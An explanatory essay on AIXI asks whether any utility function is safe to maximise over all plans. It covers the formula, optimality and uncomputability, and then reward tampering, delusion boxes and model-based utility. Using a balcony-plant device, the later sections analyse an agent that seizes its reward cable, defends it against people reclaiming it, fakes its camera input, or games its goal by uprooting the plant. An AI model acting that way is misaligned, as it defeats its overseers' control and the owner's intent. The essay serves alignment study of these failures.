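# AIXI and whether any utility function is safe to maximise over all plans

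## What it means for a utility function to be safe to maximise

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal artificial agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of the world. It treats every world that a computer program could generate as a hypothesis, gives simpler worlds more weight, and picks the course of action with the highest expected total reward across all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, but points out that it is not computable, so nobody will ever run it. Researchers study it as a limiting case. Because AIXI compares every option, it tests its goal as severely as any agent could, which raises the question of whether people could safely give such an agent any goal at all.

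In 2022 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), granted that there are "Platonic" rules for scoring plans, robust enough that the top-scoring plan is one people actually want. About utility functions, which score outcomes, he said only that there might be some that are safe for AIXI to maximise. He said that nobody is going to find these functions and that nobody should try. He added in a footnote that AIXI's beliefs could be dangerous even with a good utility function.

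### Plans, scores and a balcony plant

Suppose someone goes away for fourteen days and leaves a plant on the balcony with an automatic watering device. Each morning the device checks a soil probe, which reads either moist or dry, and then either waters the plant or does nothing. The fortnight will be mild with probability 0.7 and hot with probability 0.3. In mild weather, one watering keeps the soil moist through that evening and the next. In hot weather, the soil is dry again by the following morning.

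The device's *action* is what it does each morning, its *percept* is what it receives, and the *history* is the sequence of both so far. In the simplest case, a *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as watering every other day. There are 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, such sequences. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, such as "water whenever the probe reads dry". A fixed sequence is a policy that ignores the percepts, so "plan" can refer to both.

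A *utility function* gives each history or outcome a number, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Here the number is the count of evenings on which the soil is moist. The device cannot know the weather in advance, so it ranks plans by *expected utility*, the average score over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Watering every other day scores 14 in a mild fortnight and 7 in a hot one, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 7 = 11.9. Watering every day and watering whenever the probe reads dry both score 14 whatever the weather.

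To *argmax* over all plans is to compare every possible plan and choose one with the highest expected utility. Daily watering and watering when dry both score 14, the highest possible score, so argmax could choose either. The owner has good reason to prefer watering when dry, because daily watering rots the roots in mild weather, which is the more likely case. A plan's *intended value* is how good it is by the owner's standards, and this can differ from its score.

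The owner might patch this by deducting 0.1 for each watering. Watering-when-dry now has an expected utility of 13.09 and daily watering has 12.6. For a device that can only water or not water, the patched function works because watering-when-dry has a higher expected utility than every other plan.

If the device also has a robot arm and a roll of plastic film, it can pull up the plant, water the bare soil once and cover the pot. With no leaves drawing water and no air reaching the surface, the soil stays moist for all fourteen evenings, and the plan scores 13.9. The utility function and the owner's wish are the same as before, but the device has more plans to choose from.

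### The definition

Write $U$ for the utility function, $\pi$ for a plan and $P(h \mid \pi)$ for the probability that the agent gives to history $h$ if it follows that plan. Expected utility is then

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h).$$

Write $V(\pi)$ for the plan's intended value and $c$ for the lowest level the designers are prepared to accept. **$U$ is safe to argmax if every plan that maximises $EU$ has an intended value $V$ of at least $c$.**

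Every top-scoring plan must be fine, because the agent may pick any of them, as with the two ways of watering above. Ties also arise easily. If $U$ does not depend on some part of the outcome, a good plan may well have the same score as a harmful one that differs only in that part.

The definition requires only that the plan $U$ ranks highest be acceptable. $U$ can therefore misjudge nearly every other plan, even ranking a mediocre one above a splendid one, and still be safe to argmax. But if $U$ overrates a single bad plan enough for it to win, $U$ is unsafe, however accurate it is about the rest. Exhaustive search picks out exactly such plans, a tendency known as the optimiser's curse.

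The plan that maximises a utility function may be one that nobody has thought of, and even for the plant there are too many plans to inspect one by one. The plant has only one valve and one probe, but a policy has to fix a response to each possible run of morning readings, and over fourteen days there are 32,766 such runs. That makes 2<sup>32,766</sup> policies, a number with nearly ten thousand digits. Anyone who wants to show that a function is safe to argmax therefore needs an argument that covers every policy at once.

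Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, proposed a related standard called the *omni test*. It asks whether an AI would stay harmless, or at least fail safely, if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. He argues that safety should not depend on guesses about what an agent will never discover or be able to do. If engineers learned that a rare alignment of planets would crash a rocket's software, they would call it a bug, no matter how far off the alignment was. But the omni test applies to a whole agent, which can pass by noticing its new power and suspending itself until someone has checked it. AIXI has no separate mechanism for this, so it acts cautiously only if the highest-scoring plan is cautious. The omni test also assumes perfect knowledge, whereas the definition above leaves the agent with whatever beliefs it has, and a plan can score highest because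 those beliefs are wrong.

How many utility functions count as safe depends on the level $c$. If $c$ is set at "does no harm", a function that rewards the device for staying switched off may qualify. Far fewer functions qualify if $c$ is set at "the plant is thriving when the owner gets home". Much of the disagreement about whether safe functions are easy to find is about where to set $c$.

A best plan must also exist. Suppose a device runs for ever, and its utility is $1 - 1/n$ if it first waters on day $n$ and 0 if it never waters. Waiting one more day always scores higher, but never watering scores 0, so no plan is best. Such a function would satisfy the definition trivially, since there are no maximising plans to object to, but an agent could not choose a plan by maximising it.

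The original AIXI maximises reward, a number that arrives from outside as part of each percept, so strictly speaking, talk of AIXI's "utility function" refers to a variant. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) build a variant that can take any continuous utility function over histories, and they prove that an optimal policy exists for it. (Continuity here means, roughly, that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the score.) Part of their motive is alignment, for which a utility function that users can specify may be desirable. Their theorem does not show that anyone would like what the optimal policy does.

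### Graders without a device

A *grader* is any procedure or function that scores plans. The word misleads people into picturing an examiner or a physical device. They then worry about the wrong problem, that an agent will tamper with the device to change its score, and conclude that the solution is to make the device more secure.

With the bare pot of soil, the probe worked, the soil was moist, and the scoring rule stayed as the owner wrote it. The failure came earlier, during planning, when the rule gave a high score to a bad plan. A grader can be just a mathematical function that the agent applies to each plan before it acts, such as the expected utility formula above. Turner gives the example of a rule that scores a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking it over. Einstein is dead, so the agent cannot bribe or deceive him in the physical world. But some plans may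 have descriptions that would mislead him, and a search over all plans will find them.

Tampering with a physical scoring device is a problem for some agents, depending on what their utility function takes as input. But making the device perfectly secure would not settle whether $U$ is safe to maximise.

Turner also uses the term *grader-optimisation* for an agent whose only or main aim is a high score from a grader. An agent can use a grader without meeting this definition. A neighbour who thinks of three ways to keep the plant alive and picks the one that seems best has graded three plans, but the neighbour's aim is a live plant.

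### What "Platonic" commits anyone to

Here, a Platonic utility function is one that exists as a mathematical object and is safe to argmax, whether or not anyone could write it down. Similarly, the billionth digit of pi had a value before any machine computed it. The function need not state human values perfectly and can be quite crude, as long as the plans it ranks highest are acceptable. The idea also doesn't require belief in objective moral truths. Once someone specifies whose standards fix $V$ and where $c$ lies, whether a safe function exists is a mathematical question.

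A safe utility function could also exist in this sense without having a usable formula. There are uncountably many functions from histories to numbers but only countably many computer programs, so almost all of these functions are uncomputable.

If a grader scores plans directly and at least one plan is acceptable, then some function is safe to maximise. It gives that plan 1 and every other plan 0, so its only maximiser is acceptable. AIXI scores histories and must use its beliefs to rank plans, so whether the same construction works for AIXI depends on what its utility function takes as input.

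### Existence, findability and relevance

Turner's passage conflates three claims that need different kinds of evidence. Showing that a safe utility function exists requires a proof. Showing that people could find one, and check that they had, requires evidence about human ability. Showing that the answer is relevant to AI systems people will actually build requires evidence about engineering, and a theorem about AIXI isn't enough on its own.

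Yudkowsky's *diamond maximizer* problem illustrates how hard it can be to find a suitable utility function, even if one exists. The task is to describe a program that, on an impossibly large computer, would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The goal is very precise. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state. Even with such a precise goal and that much computing power, Yudkowsky still describes the problem as open.

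Maximising diamond is not a candidate for a safe utility function, since a universe full of diamond would be no use to anybody. Some of the difficulty of building a diamond maximiser also comes from the agent's design rather than its goal. Yudkowsky considers a simplified version that removes most of those design problems, but the goal is still hard to specify, because the agent may come to model physics in terms its designers never anticipated, and the utility function has to identify carbon atoms in that model. Any goal about things in the world, including plants, faces the same difficulty.

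Finding a safe utility function also involves recognising it, since a team could write one down by luck and be unable to tell it from unsafe ones. Cole Wyeth, announcing his work with Hutter in *AIXI with general utility functions*, hoped to place some constraints on reasonable utility functions for AIXI's variants. He did not imagine it would be easy to write down "a safe but useful one", and said that the paper does not tackle the problem directly. Requiring usefulness makes the problem hard because it raises $c$ from harmlessness to getting something done.

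Turner was pessimistic about finding a safe utility function. He gave about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent about as intelligent as the grader, and about a 90 per cent chance that nobody will do so when the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. These are one researcher's estimates, and they cover only graders that people train, a narrower class than all the functions someone might write by hand. His advice not to look for a safe function goes further than these estimates, and rests on his view that an agent built to maximise over all plans is the wrong design.

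The boldest current claim about AIXI's relevance to real AI systems comes from AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies AIXI and its variants. Its founders believe that agents trained by reinforcement learning (training through rewards) to work over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They say the claim needs to be made more rigorous and are unsure how close the convergence is. A commenter on their announcement found it plausible that a theorist could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that real AI systems, trained by the popular methods, are such a series.

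Whether anyone can find a safe utility function for AIXI is a separate question from whether real AI systems will resemble AIXI. If powerful systems come to resemble it and nobody can find a safe function for them, that is a strong reason not to build them that way. A safe function for AIXI would be only of mathematical interest if they never resemble it. Developers would also need a way to give a system the function once someone had found and checked it. A commenter on Wyeth's essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* objects that the AIXI model assumes this step, because in the model the designers can give the agent whatever utility function they like. Developers who train a neural network cannot choose its goal directly. They reward behaviour and then have to work out what goal, if any, the network has learned.

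## How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI combines a theory of prediction with a theory of decision. The theory of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who showed in the 1960s how to forecast a sequence of data while assuming only that a computer could generate it. The theory of decision is ordinary planning for the highest expected total reward. Hutter (2003) builds the combined rule step by step in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The modern textbook statement is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt.

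### Programs as candidate worlds

AIXI interacts with the world in cycles. In cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$, and the world returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter models the agent and the world as two computers that exchange messages on tapes. Neither can read the other's working memory, so nothing that happens in the world can alter the agent's machinery. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) drop this separation and study agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts.

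A candidate world is a program $q$ that takes in one action and outputs one percept per cycle, without access to future actions. AIXI starts with all such programs and gives each one the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 3-bit program gets 1/8 and a 5-bit program gets 1/32. A program's weight is also the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

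The weighting is called the *universal prior*. It is a version of Occam's razor, since short programs get most of the weight. But every program gets some, so the agent doesn't rule out any computable world before it has evidence.

Program lengths depend on the *universal Turing machine*, the reference computer that runs the programs. Switching machines adds at most the length of a translator to each program, but even a 20-bit translator can change a world's weight by a factor of about a million. *From AGI to ASI* notes that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice, and a perverse choice can give the agent very bad beliefs.

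AIXI learns by discarding, after each percept, every program that would have produced a different output in response to the same actions. The remaining programs keep their weights, and dividing each weight by the sum of the remaining weights gives that program's current probability. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest case, where each hypothesis gave the evidence a probability of either 1 or 0. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, allow random worlds, so each percept multiplies a world's weight by the probability that the percept had in that world.

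### The full formula

Suppose the agent will live for $m$ cycles and has reached cycle $k$. It then outputs

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The rightmost part takes one complete possible future, with particular actions and percepts from now until cycle $m$, and adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced the real percepts so far and would go on to produce the percepts in that future. The formula then multiplies this sum by the total reward along that future.

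AIXI then works backwards from the last cycle. For each possible last action, it adds up the results over all possible last percepts, and it keeps the action with the largest sum. It does the same for the cycle before, and continues back to the present. AIXI therefore takes the action with the highest total future reward, averaged over all programs that fit the past, assuming it will choose every later action in the same way. The formula omits the division that would turn weights into probabilities, because dividing every sum by the same number doesn't change which action has the largest.

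Maximising and averaging alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. The choice of $a_{k+1}$ is therefore inside the sum over $e_k$ and can depend on $e_k$. Computer scientists call this procedure *expectimax*.

The designers have to supply the horizon $m$, and the choice matters a lot. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a series of chess games and gets a reward of 1 for each win and no reward at any other time. An agent that looked only one move ahead would play terribly, because few moves bring a reward.

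For an agent with no fixed lifetime, designers usually multiply the reward in cycle $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t$, chosen so that the discounts add up to a finite number. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1 in total. Wyeth and Hutter compare this with an action that, each time it is taken, has a one-in-two chance of giving a reward of 2 and otherwise stops the world, so that no further percepts arrive. The standard definition assigns zero reward once the world stops, so always taking the dangerous action is worth only 2/3.

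### Two worlds and two actions

Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 0.2 per cycle in the world the first program describes and nothing in the second. Action B gives a reward of 1 per cycle in the second world and nothing in the first. Two cycles remain.

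If the agent starts with B, it gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. It can then delete the first program, and it takes B again for a total of 2. With probability 0.8 it gets nothing, deletes the second program and switches to A, for a total of 0.2. Starting with B is therefore worth

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.56.$$

If it starts with A, it gets 0.2 with probability 0.8, and then takes A again for a total of 0.4. With probability 0.2 it gets nothing, and switches to B for a total of 1. Starting with A is worth

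$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.52.$$

AIXI chooses B first, even though it assigns an 80 per cent probability to B giving no reward. If B gives a reward, AIXI chooses it again; otherwise it switches to A. Either first action reveals which world the agent is in, so the expected reward in the second cycle is 0.36 in both cases. Starting with B has a total expected reward 0.04 higher because B's expected reward in the first cycle is 0.2, while A's is 0.16.

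Suppose AIXI also has an action C that gives a reward of 0.25 in both worlds, and so reveals nothing about which world it is in. With one cycle left, C is the best choice. With two cycles left, starting with C has an expected total reward of 0.5, because AIXI learns nothing and so chooses C again. Starting with B has an expected total reward of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6, so AIXI tries B first and switches to C if B gives no reward.

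AIXI explores only when it expects the information to earn more reward later, because its formula contains no separate bonus for exploring.

### What "all plans" includes

In the first version of the example, with only A and B, there are four fixed lists of two actions. The best, B followed by B, is worth 0.4. AIXI gets 0.56 because it chooses among policies, and a policy can make the second action depend on the first percept.

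As with the balcony plant, there are far more policies than fixed lists of actions. The table counts both for an agent that has two possible actions and two possible percepts in each cycle, and that acts before receiving its first percept.

| Cycles | Fixed lists of actions | Choices a policy must specify | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 32,768 |
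| 5 | 32 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup> |

Expectimax finds the best policy without listing every one. Over ten cycles it visits 4<sup>10</sup> complete histories, or about a million, because it works out each late choice once and reuses the result. Hutter shows that it picks the same actions as a direct comparison of every policy would. AIXI therefore considers even a policy that behaves impeccably until one particular percept arrives and then does something quite different, and will follow it if it has the highest expected reward.

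Hutter has much larger sizes in mind. He pictures an agent with a video camera for input and a screen for output. Its actions and percepts take up about 2<sup>16</sup> bits per cycle, and its lifetime is at most about 2<sup>32</sup> cycles. A single cycle therefore has about 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible combinations of action and percept. The agent will never meet most of them, so it can't rely on having been in the same situation before.

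### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter's main statement about AIXI's performance is that "we expect AIXI to be universally optimal". He labels this a claim, and the theorems are narrower than it.

AIXI is defined so that no agent has a higher expected total reward when each world is weighted by the universal prior. A specialist can still beat it in a particular world, as a chess program would beat an AIXI that had never seen a chessboard.

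Solomonoff proved that if a computable probability rule generates the data, the universal prior's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The expected squared errors, summed over the infinite future, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 350.

For AIXI, this result guarantees only that it will come to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring. It doesn't guarantee correct predictions about actions AIXI never tries. If AIXI starts with a false belief that some action is disastrous, it may avoid that action for ever and never learn that the belief is false.

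No learning agent can do nearly as well in every world as an agent that knew the world from the start. In an example that Hutter calls HeavenHell, the first action determines all later rewards. In one world, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and action 0 leads to no reward ever again. In the other world, the two actions have the opposite effects. Whichever action an agent picks first, it gets no reward in one of the two worlds.

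According to Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, AIXI does not do as well as possible even in the long run, because it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior. An agent called BayesExp adds exploration to gain information, and its value, averaged over time, approaches the best possible value. Hutter also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter seem to give this result little weight, since they describe the long-run standard that BayesExp meets as the only nontrivial objective notion of optimality known for such agents.

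All of these results measure success in reward. None of them bears on whether the rewards match what anybody wanted.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same weighted average into a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score a policy $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ runs over all computable worlds, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward that the policy earns there. The weights here are the raw ones, with no division by their total. In the example with A and B, if those two worlds were the only ones, they would count 1/8 and 1/32. A policy of always taking A would then score 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.05, and AIXI's policy would score 1/8 × 0.2 + 1/32 × 2 = 0.0875.

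AIXI gets the highest possible score because the measure is defined as the quantity AIXI maximises, so the score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The measure is justified only if this average captures what people mean by intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* defends it by arguing that many informal notions of intelligence amount to doing well on some subset of computable tasks.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The objection is serious because a different agent would rank highest under different weights.

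The measure is also hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only asymptotically, so a practical intelligence test has to approximate it.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines the prior. They assume that some program computes AIXI's policy, then construct an environment designed to make that program fail.

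This world runs its own copy of AIXI and compares the copy's actions with the agent's. As long as they match, the agent gets a reward of 0. Once the agent deviates, it gets the maximum reward forever, which is worth 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since this world is a program, AIXI gives it some positive weight, $w$.

In that world, AIXI follows its own policy, so it gets 0 in every cycle. As it learns to predict this, the value it expects from its policy falls towards 0 and eventually drops below $w$. But the true world is consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so its probability is still at least $w$, and a single deviation would be worth 1 there. The expected value of deviating is therefore at least $w$, which is more than AIXI expects from its own policy. This contradicts the definition of AIXI, which follows the policy with the highest expected value.

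Some uncomputable functions are still *limit computable*, which means a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise it couldn't guide practice.

When two actions have the same value, exact AIXI can choose either, but no finite calculation may be enough to establish that the values are equal. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best value avoids this problem, and Leike and Hutter show that such an agent is limit computable. They also construct a universal machine for which coming within 1/9 of the best value is at least as hard as the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). So even a near-optimal AIXI can be impossible to implement with an ordinary program that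 has to give its answer and stop.

Leike and Hutter also state that exact AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof covers Hutter's older definition of value, which considers only futures in which the world never stops. Under that definition, an agent can oddly prefer a tiny reward in a world that goes on for ever to a reward of 1 in a world that then ends. For the newer definition, which assigns no reward after the world stops, they prove weaker bounds that leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable.

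For any single fixed lifetime, the best policy is in one sense computable. Only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime, so the best one is a finite table, and some program prints it. But nobody can write a general method that takes any lifetime and produces the right table. A best plan can therefore exist, and even have a short description, without anyone being able to identify it.

### Two early approximations

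Hutter addressed AIXI's uncomputability with AIXItl, an agent that considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. In each cycle, every such program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program could win this contest by reporting an enormous estimate of its reward. Hutter therefore admits only programs that can be proved, within a certain proof length, never to overestimate their reward. AIXItl finds these proofs by checking every string of that length. The method excludes any policy that acts well but has no provable estimate. It guards only against exaggerated estimates of reward, not against rewards for the wrong thing.

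Each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. With programs of 100 bits, $2^l$ is about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the initial search for proofs typically takes far more steps. Hutter thought a direct implementation would be possible for toy problems at best.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues published *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which describes a program that can actually be run. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that look only at recent history, and it samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all, as AIXI would. Without being told the rules, it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. *From AGI to ASI* says that the theory behind AIXI is arguably not the main driver of modern AI development.

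## What the utility function reads: rewards, observations or the world

"AIXI with utility function $U$" describes a family of agents that all use the universal prior and compare every policy, but differ in what $U$ takes as input. Hutter's AIXI adds up the rewards that arrive with its percepts. Other versions score the agent's observations, its whole history including its own actions, or the state of the world as the agent infers it. The choice matters for safety because a maximising agent will change whatever $U$ takes as input, by any means its actions allow. If that input is a signal, the agent will weigh plans that alter the signal against plans that alter what the signal was supposed to track.

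### Rewards and the channel that carries them

Hutter's agent has the utility function

$$U(h) = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_m,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in cycle $t$. Nothing in the formula depends on why a reward arrived.

Suppose the balcony device now gets its reward from a box on a shelf. Each evening the box measures the plant's health and sends a number between 0 and 1 down a cable to the device. Two hypotheses fit everything the device has seen. The plant hypothesis is that the reward equals the plant's health, and the cable hypothesis is that it equals whatever number comes down the cable. They predict different rewards only if somebody feeds a different signal into the cable, and the device could do this itself with its robot arm.

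Suppose tending the plant earns an average of 0.9 an evening and 100 evenings remain, for a total of 90. If the plant hypothesis is true, trying to feed a "1" into the cable wastes one evening and leaves 99 × 0.9 = 89.1. If the cable hypothesis is true, the attempt earns 1 every evening, for a total of 100. The attempt has the higher expected reward if the device gives the cable hypothesis a probability above about 8 per cent. With 1,000 evenings left, a probability of 1 per cent is enough.

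Once the device controls the cable, the main threat to its reward is someone taking the cable back, so plans that make this less likely score higher. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI would arguably seek power in this way whatever form of reward its creators chose, even at their expense. They cite a 2022 article by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*.

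The argument assumes that the agent considers the cable hypothesis, which AIXI does because its prior includes every computable world. It also assumes that the prior does not favour the plant hypothesis too strongly. If the shortest program for the cable hypothesis were seven bits longer, its probability would fall below 1 per cent, and the device would not test it with 1,000 evenings left but would with 10,000.

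The agent must also be able to reach the channel and keep control of it against people who object. A chess program that can only output legal moves has no obvious way to blackmail its programmers, however far ahead it plans.

Critics of such arguments also point out that tampering can be possible without being likely, since an agent may find the intended task easier. Ease affects AIXI's choice only by changing expected reward. A device that is certain of full reward every evening gains nothing by tampering. But if the intended task earns even slightly less than full reward, the extra reward from tampering can, over a long enough future, exceed the reward lost in the attempt.

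Turner raises a different objection, about trained agents. Rewards change a network's computations during training, and the resulting network need not pursue reward. That may well be true of trained networks, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

### Observations and the delusion box

Designers could drop the outside reward and give the agent a rule for scoring what it observes:

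$$U(h) = g(o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_m).$$

The plant's owner might install a camera and let $g$ count the evenings on which the picture shows green leaves. There is then no reward cable to seize, but a photograph of a healthy plant in front of the lens scores as well as a healthy plant. Reward is a special case of this design, in which $g$ reads one particular number in each percept. Peter de Blanc used a utility function of this type in a 2009 paper on unbounded utilities and called it perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption. He compared it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves.

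*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalises the photograph as a *delusion box*. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function $d$. The world produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$, so it can leave the observation unchanged or replace it with any other. The box is part of the environment, so even an agent like AIXI, whose own workings the environment cannot alter, could use one.

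*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out their argument for an agent that maximises reward. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box gives a reward of 1 per cycle if it exists, so trying to use it is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $rp + (1 - p)$, which assumes full reward in every world without a box. With $r = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$, trying is worth at least 0.9 and leaving it alone at most 0.64. Trying is better whenever $p$ exceeds $1/(2 - r)$, or about 0.71 here. If the box exists, the agent can become almost certain of it by exploring, and it then uses the box.

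Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about two other agents. One aims to make a particular observation sequence appear, so it shows itself that sequence. The other scores points for predicting its next observation, so it feeds itself a stream it can predict. Hibbard points out that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. They also don't depend on the universal prior, so changing how the agents form beliefs would not remove the problem.

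A *knowledge-seeking agent* prefers histories it had considered improbable. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not consistently choose the box. This makes sense because observations it wrote for itself cannot surprise it. Few people want such an agent, though, because its only aim is to be surprised.

"Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for this. The device with the photograph can correctly infer that the real plant is dying, but its utility function doesn't depend on that fact.

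### Histories that include the agent's actions

A broader design lets $U$ read actions as well as observations:

$$U(h) = U(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots).$$

Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI uses this kind of function, which lets the owner deduct points if the agent puts a photograph in front of the camera. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) says the main advantage of utility functions over plain reward is that the goal can refer to the agent's actions, which can prevent this kind of self-delusion.

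But the owner has to know which actions to penalise. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that the agent would exploit any flaw in the instructions against faking observations, so the instructions would have to be perfect. A rule against covering the lens doesn't stop the device from persuading a neighbour to hold up a picture. The same sequence of motor commands can also be harmless in one world and build a delusion box in another. A history-based function can distinguish the two cases only as far as the history gives evidence of which world the agent is in, and only if the designers anticipated both.

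Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed leaving part of the goal open. The agent has a pool of candidate utility functions $U_1, U_2, \ldots$, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. In the notation used here, it maximises the expected value of

$$U(h) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid h)\, U_i(h).$$

A maximiser's behaviour depends on the rule for $P(U_i \mid h)$. If the agent computes these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using a model that accounts for its own influence on the evidence, no plan can raise the expected probability of a candidate utility function. If the rule ignores that influence, the agent can gain by producing evidence for whichever candidate is easiest to satisfy.

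### The world as the agent models it

Mennen's own proposal goes past the history to the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses. A world-program $q$ and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in that world, including events the agent never observes. So the utility function can have the form $U(q, a_{1:m})$. In AIXI's formula, the total reward sits outside the sum over programs. Mennen moves it inside and replaces it, which gives

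$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} U(q, a_{1:m})\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

at the right-hand end. The rest of the formula stays as it was.

The photograph no longer helps, because $U$ depends on the plant itself, which is brown in the programs where the device covers its lens, even though the camera shows green leaves. Mennen concludes that there is no danger of the agent faking its inputs to raise its score. That holds as long as $U$ correctly identifies the plant in each program.

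Hibbard's version uses a single model, the most probable program given the history, which he calls $q_0$. Let $z$ be a possible sequence of internal states of that program. The utility of a history is then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z),$$

the average score of the hidden states that might lie behind it. He suggests a training period with a different utility function, during which the agent learns its model, before the real goal takes over.

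He tests the idea on two toy worlds. In one, a switch is either on or off. It gets a new random setting every fourth step and stays fixed in between. The agent scores a point whenever its previous action matched the switch's current setting. It can observe the switch or replace its observations with anything it chooses. The agent chooses to observe the switch, because it will then be right on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it faked its observations, it would lose track of the switch and average 0.5.

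The agent in this example needs accurate observations because the switch keeps changing unpredictably. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the model would place no extra value on continuing to observe. He also states that he offers examples and no proof for a broad class of agents.

Model-based utility also doesn't fix a badly chosen goal. If $U$ measures the true moisture of the soil, the device still gets the highest utility by pulling up the plant and covering the pot with film.

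A utility function that reads only the history can lead to the same actions as one that reads programs. Let $U(h)$ be the average of $U(q, a_{1:m})$ over all programs $q$ that fit $h$, weighted by their probabilities. AIXI with this function takes the same actions as Mennen's agent. Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly, so the history-based function is uncomputable even when each program is simple to score. The advantage of model-based utility is that the goal is easier to write down, provided that the designers can recognise what is inside the programs.

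### The ontology problem

A model's *ontology* is the set of things it contains, such as atoms, plants or bank balances. AIXI gives more prior weight to shorter programs and eliminates programs that fail to predict its percepts. Neither step requires a program to contain anything that resembles a plant.

The original device has a single soil probe, whose reading depends on the number of days since the last watering and on whether the fortnight is hot. A program that stores those two facts predicts every reading the device has ever had. A program that simulates a whole plant makes the same predictions but is much longer. If it is 50 bits longer, AIXI gives it about a quadrillionth of the shorter program's weight, and more evidence of the same kind never changes that ratio. The shorter program doesn't represent leaves or roots, so a utility function defined on the plant's health has nothing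 to evaluate there.

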